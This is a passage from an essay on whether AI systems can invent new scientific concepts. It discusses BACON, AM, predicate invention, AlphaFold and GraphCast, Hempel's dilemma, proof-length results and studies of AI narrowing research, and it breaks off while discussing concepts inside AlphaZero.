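The program treats each new ratio or product as another column of measurements and applies the same rules to it. Three planets are enough to show how this leads to Kepler's third law. *D* is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and *P* is the time it takes to orbit it, in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
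|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* to get *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies them to get *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet.

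Calling *D*³/*P*² a new concept would be generous. It qualifies as what philosophers call a "theoretical term", a word such as "gene" that stands for something not directly observed. But anyone can calculate it from the two columns, so Simon and his co-authors distinguished it from what they called intrinsic properties, such as mass, which a scientist has to postulate before calculating them.

### A property that no instrument reported

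An example shows how BACON adds an intrinsic property. Someone connects three wires, one at a time, to a battery and measures the current each time, then repeats this with another battery.

| | Wire X | Wire Y | Wire Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Battery B | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The current depends on the wire, but "X", "Y" and "Z" are only names, and BACON can't multiply or divide a name. So it gives each wire a number copied from the first row: 2 for X, 4 for Y and 6 for Z.

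With only battery A, this achieves nothing. The program has used three numbers to record three readings, and the "law" that the current equals the wire's number would be true whatever the currents had been. With battery B, every current is 1.5 times the wire's number. The currents could have been 3, 9 and 4, and then the wires' numbers would have been useless. Four numbers (three for the wires and the 1.5) now account for six readings, and the saving grows with the table. Twenty wires and ten batteries would give 200 readings, which 29 numbers could reproduce.

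The numbers can also be used to predict new readings. If a fourth wire carries a current of 10 with battery A, it should carry 15 with battery B, and a reading of 12 would count against the whole scheme. A physicist would recognise the wire's number as a measure of its conductance, the inverse of electrical resistance, although the only instrument in the experiment measured current.

BACON did the same with a property from the history of physics. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe how the Scottish chemist Joseph Black arrived at the idea of specific heat in about 1760. Chemists knew that equal amounts of hot and cold water, when mixed, settle halfway between the two temperatures. Mixtures of different substances confused them. A kilogram of water at 80 degrees and a kilogram of mercury at 20 degrees settle at about 78 degrees,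 not 50, although many chemists went on believing that only the amounts mattered. Black resolved this by giving each substance a number *c*, its specific heat. If *m* is mass and *T* is the starting temperature, the final temperature is

(*c*₁*m*₁*T*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂*T*₂) / (*c*₁*m*₁ + *c*₂*m*₂)

BACON started with water in both containers, then tried mercury and alcohol in the second. It gave each substance a number based on the results: 1 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol. At this stage the numbers mostly repeated the data. Then BACON put mercury in the first container, and the same numbers fitted the new results. Langley and Zytkow point out that a definition with no content had become a claim that an experiment could refute. The philosopher Clark Glymour had described the same pattern in human science and called it bootstrapping.

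Black may not have worked the way BACON did. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that he probably had a guiding idea, because he distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which a thermometer measures. If he also assumed that mixing leaves the total quantity of heat unchanged, the law follows with almost no search. They admit that the discovery looks so easy in hindsight that it is hard to see why able scientists missed it. The data Black used were 25 to 35 years old. One likely reason for the delay is that nobody had thought to attach a number to the substance itself, which BACON does automatically whenever names appear in its table.

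BACON's method also bears on Kuhn's point that students learn "mass" together with Newton's laws. Simon and colleagues discuss two blocks joined by a stretched spring. When released, the blocks accelerate towards each other, and the ratio of their accelerations is always the same for that pair. Listing the ratios for *n* blocks takes *n*² numbers, but giving each block a mass takes only *n*. Masses also imply, as a list of ratios does not, that if X accelerates twice as much as Y, and Y three times as much as Z, then X must accelerate six times as much as Z. To get the masses, someone picks one block as the standard and assigns the others numbers that make the law hold. The term and the law are therefore introduced together, as Kuhn said, but the procedure is simple enough to program.

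However, BACON can only add new properties to the things in its table, not new kinds of things. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, gave it the weights of oxygen that combine with one gram of nitrogen in three different gases: 1.14, 0.57 and 2.28 grams. It found that these are 2, 1 and 4 times 0.57. A modern chemist would explain those whole numbers by atoms, but BACON only prints them and cannot propose that matter comes in particles. The group wrote a separate program, DALTON, to build models of molecules, but they supplied the atoms themselves.

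### A learner that invents "parent"

Logic gives a clearer view of what a new term adds. In inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, a learner receives facts and examples and looks for rules that connect them. Suppose the facts say only who is whose mother and who is whose father, and the examples are pairs of grandparents and grandchildren. A learner restricted to those two words needs four rules, because a grandparent can be a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother or a father's father. It can do better by making up a word, here called *p*. The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and":

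- grandparent(A, B) ← p(A, C), p(C, B)
- p(A, B) ← mother(A, B)
- p(A, B) ← father(A, B)

The learner has invented "parent" without being given the English word, which researchers call predicate invention. It adds the new word because it selects for short sets of rules, much as the minimum description length principle does. The word saves more rules for more distant ancestors. Great-grandparents would take eight rules without it, and ancestors *n* generations back would take 2ⁿ, but with it three rules are always enough.

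This looks like mere abbreviation, since anyone can replace *p* with "mother or father" and recover the longer rules. Langley and Zytkow say the same of every term BACON invents. They consider this a virtue, because a theory whose terms all translate back into observations is easy to test. Someone who believes in the barrier could take it as an admission that the program's terms add nothing new.

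But some invented words cannot be translated away. Suppose a country gives a title to anyone who was born there and has a monarch among their ancestors, however distant. A learner that already has *p* could use another new word, *r*:

- title(B) ← born_here(B), r(B)
- r(B) ← p(A, B), monarch(A)
- r(B) ← p(A, B), r(A)

The term *r* means "of royal descent", and its definition contains *r* itself, so substituting the definition doesn't eliminate the term. Without *r*, the learner would need one rule for a monarch one generation back, another for two generations, and so on without end. It couldn't use "title" to carry descent from one generation to the next, because some of the ancestors might have been born abroad. The learner therefore has to invent a term to state this law in a finite set of rules, and can then do it in three lines. This counts against the ideas that new terms are always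 unnecessary and that machines can't introduce them.

A learner could invent endlessly many words, most of them useless, so earlier systems relied on people to set limits, such as templates for the rules the systems could consider. More recent work uses large pretrained models to suggest the words. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model trained on images and text to propose predicates for a robot, written as short programs. The system kept the predicates that helped the robot predict the effects of its actions and plan ahead, and was tested in five simulated settings. A general model thus proposes concepts, and a narrower search selects among them. But the general model was trained on a great deal of human writing, so the words it proposes may be new only to the robot.

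### Fourteen people and Kepler's data

Simon also tested the thesis on people. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets and asked them to find a law connecting the two sets of numbers. The participants did not know where the numbers came from or what they measured. Four found Kepler's third law and a fifth came very close. Recordings of the participants talking aloud as they worked show that they tried one type of formula after another, using heuristics similar to BACON's. Qin and Simon found no sign of a special creative process, and concluded that people with the intelligence to do well at a good university could repeat the discovery under similar conditions.

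David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter drew the opposite conclusion in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). They argued that if students needed about an hour for BACON's task and Kepler took 13 years, the students and BACON were not doing what Kepler did. Kepler began with a mass of observations and with beliefs about musical harmony, geometry and the divine order of the heavens, and he had to work out which quantities to compare. BACON's programmers had already done that by giving it two columns of relevant numbers. In their view, choosing how to represent a situation is the core of discovery, and a program that starts from a finished representation skips that step.

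Years before this objection, Langley and colleagues had admitted that BACON's programmer provides the relevant variables, and that a deeper account would have to explain how scientists choose them. They hoped to find that explanation in other programs that would supply BACON's input, but the objection is right about BACON itself. The students' success shows only that the last stage of Kepler's work was ordinary problem solving, because they did no other stage.

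How much this matters depends on the discovery, because human scientists are sometimes given their variables too. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a Swiss geometry teacher, went to a physics lecture that mentioned the four known wavelengths of light from hydrogen. He found a formula that fitted them and used it to predict further wavelengths correctly. No theory explained the formula until Niels Bohr's, about thirty years later. Balmer's task was the same kind as BACON's, and he is still credited with a discovery. Ohm's law is an intermediate case. Bradshaw and colleagues call the final step, in 1826, straightforward, but it was straightforward only because other people had already invented steady sources of current and an instrument to measure it.

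The objection also doesn't change the fact that BACON invented properties. Someone chose to record which wire was in the circuit, but the data did not include conductance. Similarly, from Farr's tables of cholera deaths sorted by water supply, a program like BACON might have given each supply a number for how deadly it was and tested that number in the next epidemic. That would have been a useful discovery, but it would not have introduced the idea of a microbe.

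### Surprise and recognition

Critics like Wolf complain that machines answer questions but don't ask them. Simon replied that people come across new problems while working on old ones, and he used his own career as the example. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying the people who ran activities there. From economic theory, he expected officials to split the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same benefit. Nobody was doing that, and he couldn't see how anyone could, since there was no way to compare the two benefits. Instead, each department argued for its own share. This raised the question of how people make decisions when they can't work out the best one, and he spent the next fifty years on it.

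Simon and Deepak Kulkarni had written KEKADA, a program that imitates the research of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who worked out how the body makes urea. It forms expectations about its experiments and looks for an explanation when a surprising result violates one of them. But Simon acknowledged that he had not worked out which heuristics the program would have needed to make his own discovery. Surprise also depends on prior knowledge. The officials' behaviour in Milwaukee struck Simon as odd because he had studied economics, and it would have seemed natural to him otherwise.

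In Simon's other example, he found a formula and then explained it. In any long book, about half of the different words appear exactly once, a sixth appear twice and a twelfth appear three times. He saw that these fractions fit 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), where *i* is the number of appearances. BACON could have found that formula. Simon then wanted a process that would produce such fractions. They reminded him of expressions he had met in probability, and he confirmed the resemblance in a book of mathematical tables. He then pictured an author writing a book word by word. When a word that has appeared *k* times appears again, it moves from the group of words with *k* appearances to the group with *k* + 1. The proportions stay steady if as many words enter each group as leave it.

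None of these steps looks mysterious, which was Simon's point. But they drew on probability theory, half-remembered mathematical tables and an image of someone writing a book. If insight is recognition, a system needs a large stock of things to recognise, from more than one field. John Snow's comparison of cholera with smallpox also depended on knowledge from more than one field. Simon's account therefore makes conceptual change much less mysterious, but does not imply that a narrow system could achieve it. A large language model has a far larger stock of things to recognise than BACON had.

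### The Automated Mathematician

The most ambitious early attempt at inventing concepts was Douglas Lenat's program AM, the Automated Mathematician, from the mid-1970s. According to Langley and Zytkow, it began with about 100 basic concepts, including sets, lists and equality. It made new ones by generalising, specialising and combining the old, and used heuristics to select the interesting ones. It reached the natural numbers, multiplication and prime numbers, and the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It did this without a table of data or instructions on what to look for.

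In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown examined why AM had worked so well. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic, and made new concepts by altering those programs. In Lisp, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. If AM deleted the condition about first items, the program tested only whether two lists have the same length, which is a short step from the concept of number. This small change led to such an important idea because the two tests have similar programs in Lisp. As AM's concepts became more complicated and their programs longer, small changes rarely produced anything worthwhile, and its discoveries all but stopped. Djajadikerta cites AM as an early warning for today's AI, since many of its concepts were already implicit in the way it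 represented mathematics.

This explains AM's success well, but calling the success fake would be too harsh. Every learner needs an inductive bias, which makes it prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. AM's bias came from Lisp, and human mathematicians also inherit a notation that makes some ideas easier to reach than others. The important difference is that mathematicians have repeatedly designed a new notation when the old one stopped leading to new ideas, and AM couldn't. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also alter its own heuristics, but a person had again designed the richer language that let it do so.

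King, who built one of the first robot scientists, surveys the field in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). He credits BACON with showing that a machine can carry out part of discovery as a series of explicit operations, at least in restricted fields. But he says it is still unresolved how a machine can transform its own language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify, which is the problem AM and EURISKO took on.

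### Where the programs stop on Thagard's scale

The group's book *Scientific Discovery* (1987) argued against the belief that discovery is too romantic to analyse. In his review, *Computerized Creativity*, Thagard praised the book for showing how fertile the computational approach could be. His scale of conceptual change, published a few years later, can be used to measure how far the programs got.

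BACON, AM and the learners that invent predicates all add new concepts. BACON's are properties such as specific heat. GLAUBER, another program by Langley and colleagues, goes a little further by adding kinds. From twelve facts about how substances taste and react, such as that hydrochloric acid tastes sour, it sorted the substances into classes matching acids, alkalis and salts. It also produced laws about whole classes, such as that acids react with alkalis to form salts. It could group classes under broader ones, as chemists did when they put alkalis and metals together as bases. STAHL, which works out what substances are made of, adds new parts, and it retraced the reasoning that led chemists to phlogiston. All these changes belong to the middle of Thagard's scale, where a new term or link joins a structure that otherwise stays the same. None of the programs moves an existing kind to another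 branch, as Copernicus did with the Earth, or changes the principle of classification, as Darwin did.

BACON's table for Kepler's law has a row for the Earth and gives distances from the Sun. Copernicus had already made both of those choices, so BACON did not have to. Simon would have answered that making those choices is also a search, and in this case a fairly small one. Ptolemy's seven planets and the Earth make eight bodies. A program could try each of them as the centre with every possible set of the others as its planets, which gives 1,024 combinations, and look for the one with the simplest law. But BACON could not vary the centre. A person would have had to build that larger search space for it, which was Bundy's worry about machines and creativity.

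## The case that useful discovery can do without new concepts

BACON could not have come up with the idea that the planets orbit the Sun, but astronomers predicted eclipses for many centuries before Copernicus proposed it. They relied on regularities such as the Metonic cycle, in which the phases of the Moon fall on the same dates again after 235 lunar months, or almost exactly 19 years. Shalyt and colleagues compare today's predictive AI to this kind of astronomy, and to Ptolemy's optics, which described refraction well although it rested on a mistaken idea of how people see. They mean the comparison as a warning, but someone who only needs a calendar loses little by not knowing why the cycle holds. On this third view, narrow systems may never invent a concept, but this may hardly matter, because most of the practical benefit of science comes from predicting and designing things with concepts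 that scientists already have.

### Proteins, weather and crystals

Three systems, all from Google DeepMind, are the usual examples.

| System | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | A protein's sequence of amino acids, and the sequences of related proteins | The position of each atom except hydrogen, with an estimate of how reliable it is |
| GraphCast | The state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago | Its state six hours from now, which the model can take as a new input to look further ahead |
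| GNoME | A proposed crystal, with its elements and their arrangement | Its energy, which indicates whether it would be stable or break down into other compounds |

A laboratory can need months or years to work out the shape of one protein, and by 2021 laboratories had done so for about 100,000 proteins out of billions of known sequences. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report how AlphaFold's second version did in a 2020 blind contest to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet released. AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

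In August 2026, Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that Google DeepMind had dissolved the team mostly because it had done what it set out to do. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predicted structures, and FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on* reports that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries use it. Competitors have overtaken AlphaFold in some areas. Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an atlas of 1.1 billion structures from a model called ESMFold2. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, reports more than twice the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how small molecules fit into proteins. Predicting how a protein changes shape as it works remains difficult.

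GraphCast, a forecasting model published in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather records. Its developers compared its ten-day forecasts with those of the leading conventional model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and how far ahead the forecast looked. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of them, and it produced each forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, began issuing forecasts from a version retrained on its own data. A 16-day forecast takes 0.3 per cent of the computing the agency's conventional model needs, but the first version was worse at predicting the strength of hurricanes.

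GNoME has the weakest record of the three. Its developers compared its 2.2 million crystals with one another and with known materials, and about 381,000 still looked stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures by the time the results appeared in 2023. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained rare radioactive elements. GNoME's output is still mainly a list of candidates. Newer systems such as Microsoft's MatterGen instead start with a requested property and propose crystals to suit it.

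None of these systems gave science a new term, yet AlphaFold and GraphCast are very useful. Shalyt and colleagues' table puts protein and weather prediction in the same category as the transistor. But nobody has measured what share of the benefits of science comes from work of this kind. The third view rests on examples here, as Wolf's claim about the "lion's share" did.

The examples also depend on more theory than they seem to. GNoME learned from energies that physicists had calculated with quantum mechanics, so it quickly approximates the results of a theory that took a conceptual revolution to produce. GraphCast learned from weather records in which the European Centre had filled the gaps between stations, balloons and satellites using a conventional model built on the physics of moving air. AlphaFold's developers gave it the related sequences because they knew that proteins evolve, and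 designed parts of the network around the geometry of triangles because the distances between any three points in a structure must be consistent. A narrow system can predict very well without inventing concepts, but all three of these relied on concepts that people had already invented.

### The theoretician's dilemma

Philosophers of science have long asked whether theoretical terms are necessary. Carl Hempel gave the question its best-known form in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). The argument assumes that the purpose of terms such as "gene" and "electrical resistance" is to connect some observations with others. If the terms fail to do this, science doesn't need them. If they succeed, a law could connect the same observations directly, so science doesn't need the terms in that case either.

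The logician William Craig proved in 1953 that a theory can be replaced by one that uses only observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences. His theorem applies to any theory written in a formal language with axioms that a machine can recognise, however its vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical terms.

The proof relies on the fact that a machine can work through every possible proof in the original theory and list, one after another, the consequences that contain no theoretical terms. For the wires and batteries that BACON studied, one entry might be "if wire X carries 2 with battery A and 3 with battery B, and wire Y carries 4 with battery A, then wire Y carries 6 with battery B". This follows from the theory of conductance but does not mention conductance. We can call the entries A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.

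These entries could almost serve as the axioms of the new theory. The difficulty is that people must be able to check whether a given sentence is an axiom, and a list without an end doesn't allow that. If a sentence hasn't appeared among the first million entries, it may still appear later. Craig therefore replaced each entry with one that repeats it as many times as its place in the list:

- A₁
- A₂ and A₂
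- A₃ and A₃ and A₃

The repetition doesn't change the meaning, but the number of copies identifies which list entry to check. If a sentence makes the same statement five times, the machine runs the list to the fifth entry and compares that entry with the statement. If they match, the sentence is an axiom; otherwise it isn't.

The new theory is useless in practice, as Craig more or less acknowledged. It has infinitely many axioms, none of which explains any other, and the only way to write them down is to start from the theory they are supposed to replace. The law about royal titles had the same problem on a small scale, since without a term for royal descent it needed a separate rule for every generation. Stephen Kleene had proved something close to the converse in 1952, that under mild conditions a few extra terms can turn such an endless list into a finite set of axioms.

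Hempel answered the dilemma by denying that theoretical terms serve only for strict deduction. One of his examples treats "white phosphorus" as a theoretical term. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, burns the skin and catches fire in air at about 30°C. Each statement says what happens if a sample is white phosphorus, but none is enough to prove that it is. A sample that smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine but fails to catch fire does not refute the theory, because it may be something else. Strictly speaking, the theory has no observational consequences, and Craig's method would produce only truisms. Yet a chemist who notices the smell and the burns will suspect phosphorus and keep the sample cool.

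A learning program could do this too, without the word. Given records of many samples, including which ones caught fire, it would learn that the smell, the burns and the fire go together. But it would need records of fires, whereas a chemist who knows the theory can predict the fire from the smell without having seen phosphorus burn.

Craig's list contains no theoretical terms, but it is derived from a finished theory and includes everything the theory implies about observations, even those nobody has made. A trained predictor is built from measurements already made, so Craig's theorem gives the third view no evidence that such a predictor could match a theory.

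### A shorter way up a ladder

Even when a theory and a list agree about every observation, reaching a conclusion without the theory's extra concepts can take far too long. Kurt Gödel announced the first result of this kind in 1936. He compared a formal theory of whole numbers with one that can also refer to sets of whole numbers. Some theorems can be proved in both but have much shorter proofs in the second, with no computable limit on how much shorter.

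Gödel's richer theory also proves things that the poorer one can't, so part of its advantage may come from assuming more. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov separately found examples in which the assumptions stay the same. They compared proofs that use lemmas, which are intermediate results that a mathematician proves once and then uses repeatedly, with proofs that don't. Logicians had known since the 1930s that lemmas can always be removed, but Statman and Orevkov showed that removing them can make a proof vastly longer.

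In one example, a climber can reach rung 0 of a ladder, and if the climber can reach a rung, they can also reach the next one. The task is to prove that the climber can reach rung 65,536 without assuming mathematical induction, which would prove it for all rungs at once. Proving it directly, one rung at a time, takes 65,536 steps.

A new concept shortens the proof that the climber can reach rung 65,536. Call a number *k* "good" if, from any rung within reach, the climber can get 2ᵏ rungs higher. Then 0 is good, because 2⁰ is 1 and the next rung is always within reach. If *k* is good, so is *k* + 1, because climbing 2ᵏ rungs twice takes the climber up 2ᵏ⁺¹ rungs. Applying this step 16 times, starting from 0, proves that 16 is good, so the climber can reach rung 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

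The same move works again one level up. Call *k* "very good" if adding 2ᵏ to any good number always gives another good number. By the same reasoning, 0 is very good, and *k* + 1 is very good whenever *k* is. Four steps now prove that 4 is very good, so 0 + 2⁴, or 16, is good. For a higher rung the savings become absurd. These are the repeated steps it takes to reach rung 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, leaving out the few lines that introduce each concept:

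| Concepts in the proof | Repeated steps |
|---|---|
| None | A number with 19,729 digits |
| "Good" | 65,536 |
| "Good" and "very good" | 16 |
| One more of the same kind | 4 |

The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, a number with only 81 digits, so nobody could ever write out the first proof. The word "good" is dispensable in principle, since anyone can replace it with its definition. But the climber needs to be able to prove something general about good numbers and then use it again. This answers part of Hempel's dilemma, because a term that only connects observations may still be the only practical way to get from one to the other.

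It is less clear how far this carries over to science. Logicians built these examples as worst cases, and nobody has shown that predicting the weather or the shape of a protein is like climbing the ladder. A neural network also isn't limited to proofs without lemmas, since the features in its internal representation might serve the same purpose without having names. Jumper and colleagues tracked AlphaFold's prediction through the layers of the network. For one protein the right structure appeared early, while for another the network revised the structure several times and needed almost all of its layers. The results on proof length are therefore a good argument that some intermediate concepts are necessary, but not that they must be concepts a scientist would recognise.

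### Radio waves and pea plants

The more serious objection to the third view is that a predictor would miss some discoveries. Djajadikerta argues that a system trained on mid-nineteenth-century electromagnetic measurements might have predicted them all perfectly and still not have found radio.

Michael Faraday had discovered that a changing magnetic field produces an electric field. In the 1860s Maxwell added that a changing electric field produces a magnetic one. Each field can then regenerate the other, and the disturbance travels through empty space at a speed of

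*v* = 1/√(μ₀ε₀)

where μ₀ and ε₀ are constants that describe the strength of magnetic and electric forces. Physicists could measure them with coils and charged jars on a laboratory bench. The values available to Maxwell gave a speed of about 311,000 kilometres per second, and Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light at about 315,000. Maxwell concluded that light was a wave of this kind. Since nothing in his equations limited the length of the waves, much longer ones should exist as well, and Heinrich Hertz produced some in the late 1880s.

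The currents in laboratory circuits of the 1860s changed too slowly for Maxwell's extra effect to show. A program that learned from those readings could have ignored the effect while losing almost no accuracy, so its training would not have led it towards radio. Nobody has run this experiment, but the effect was so small that Djajadikerta's conclusion is hard to avoid for a program that only fits readings. A program that compared laws with each other would have had further evidence, because without Maxwell's addition the laws of electricity and magnetism contradict the conservation of charge wherever a current is charging a metal plate.

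Djajadikerta's second example is heredity. For centuries breeders recorded which animals they mated and what the offspring looked like. An AI trained on their records could predict the size, colour or yield of the next generation, but it would not discover genes or the DNA that carries them. Without those discoveries, nobody would have developed genetically modified crops or gene therapy.

The part about DNA is convincing, because no breeding record contains any chemistry. The part about the gene is doubtful, since Gregor Mendel inferred it from breeding results in the 1860s. In one experiment he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones and let the offspring fertilise themselves. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. When he grew 565 plants from the round seeds, 193 produced only round seeds and 372 produced both kinds, a ratio close to 1 to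 2. Both ratios follow if each plant carries two units for seed shape, passes on one at random, and has wrinkled seeds only when both units are of the wrinkled kind. These units are latent variables, quantities that are not in the data but are added to a model to explain it. A program that could add latent variables might well have found the units from Mendel's counts, though Mendel had chosen pure-bred plants and traits with two clear forms, which ordinary breeders' records seldom offer.

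So narrow systems might have discovered genes as a way to keep track of inheritance, much as BACON found conductance, but gene editing also required chemists and microscopists to discover what genes are made of. Anyone who holds the third view can accept this. People would keep looking for new concepts while machines made the most of existing ones. That division of labour depends on people continuing to look, and Djajadikerta fears "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving within current theories while scientists lose the capacity to ask new kinds of questions.

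Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that science is prone to this even without AI. The paper compares science to a learning program that always moves downhill and stops in the nearest valley, although a deeper one may lie beyond the next ridge. One of its examples is fluid flow. Physicists have had equations for it since the 1840s but still lack a satisfactory theory of turbulence, and Mabrok suspects this is partly because the equations treat a fluid as continuous when it consists of molecules. However, the difficulty of a problem is poor evidence that a better theory exists. If one does, a model like GraphCast could reduce the pressure to find it, since forecasters can now get good predictions without solving the equations.

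### What 41 million papers show

Djajadikerta's evidence that AI is already narrowing science is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 41 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of them, or 0.75 per cent, as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Experts who labelled a sample by hand mostly agreed with its classifications.

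A second model then turned each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers with similar content lie close together. Within each field, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the centre *c* of their points *p*ᵢ, and measured the distance to the farthest one:

knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63 per cent smaller for the AI papers. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70 per cent of about 200 subfields. The amount of available data did much to explain where scientists used AI, while funding and the original importance of a topic explained little. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other. The researchers interpret this as a sign of crowding around popular problems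 instead of the growth of new fields.

The comparison is between papers that use AI and papers that don't, so it does not establish that science as a whole covers less ground than it used to. Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate cause from correlation, and that their method misses AI use that a paper doesn't mention. Their measure may also rate two papers on different subjects as similar because both abstracts describe a neural network. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found a similar problem in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Biomedical papers seemed to be growing more alike, but much of the change disappeared when they filtered out standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions. The range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed. But the researchers looked at all papers together,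 so they could easily have missed a narrowing among the small share that use AI.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a larger gap, using a cruder measure that depends less on wording. In most fields, the five most popular topics make up a share of AI-based work 20 percentage points higher than their share of other work. The narrowing among papers that use AI is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

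This narrowing of research may not be permanent. Most of the papers in Hao and colleagues' study predate large language models, and their most common methods are narrow, such as programs that classify images. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Joshua Gans in which AI with limited abilities makes familiar topics easier to study, so scientists stay with them, while more capable AI leads scientists to explore. The paper also mentions evidence that AI has sometimes drawn researchers towards neglected areas.

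Research on a narrower range of topics can also still produce new concepts, as plate tectonics did from within a single field. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) comes closer to measuring concepts. In a sample of over a million papers, the researchers counted unusual combinations of existing knowledge and phrases that had not appeared before. Papers that applied an existing AI tool stood out for new combinations, but much less for new phrases. Papers that adapted an AI model to their own problem stood out more for new phrases. This fits the idea that off-the-shelf prediction mostly recombines existing knowledge. But a new phrase is weak evidence of a new concept, because researchers who adapt a model usually name it, and the name would count as a new phrase.

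## What is fixed in chess, translation and image recognition systems

The argument that science is different starts from the claim that chess, translation and image recognition each have a fixed set of possible answers. This claim is easy to check because the engineers who build such systems have to specify what they can output.

### Moves, labels and word pieces

Chess fits the claim well. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that its neural network gives a probability to each of

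8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672

encoded moves. The 8 × 8 stands for the square where the piece starts. Of the 73 ways to move it, 56 are straight lines (one to seven squares in any of eight directions), 8 are knight's jumps, and 9 are for pawns that reach the far side of the board and become a knight, bishop or rook. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probability to zero.

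The exact number of outputs depends on the encoding. The chess network studied in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) has 1,858. But with either encoding, the designers could list every possible answer before training began.

The claim fits only some image recognition systems. From 2010 to 2017, researchers held a yearly competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which programs chose among 1,000 labels. "Giraffe" was not on the list, so a program shown a giraffe could not give the right answer. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers and finds the phrase whose numbers best match the picture's. The user can supply any phrases, so the fixed list was the designers' choice rather than a requirement of the task.

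Translation hardly fits the claim. A neural translator writes by choosing one word piece after another from a fixed list, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. A list of 30,000 pieces allows about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ sequences of 20 pieces. Most are nonsense, but some include words that nobody has used before. A translator could have assembled "doomscrolling" from "doom", "scroll" and "ing" before anyone coined it. The list typically includes single letters too, so the program can spell words that the longer pieces can't form.

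A list of word pieces is therefore no more restrictive than an alphabet. Einstein wrote his papers on relativity in the same letters as other German physicists, and the output space of a translator into German contains all of those papers. The translator's training could still prevent it from writing them. Programs do have trouble with new words. According to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym almost halved translation performance on average. This weakness lies in what the programs have learned, so better training could reduce it.

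Of the three tasks, only chess clearly has the kind of fixed output space the argument needs. Chess is also where researchers have looked hardest for new concepts inside a program, and they have found some.

### Concepts inside AlphaZero

None of AlphaZero's 4,672 outputs means "attack the king" or "give up a pawn for a better position". If the program uses such ideas, they must be in its internal representation, the numbers that the network computes between receiving the board position and choosing a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many features there that correspond closely to human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). AlphaZero had developed them during training, without seeing any human games.

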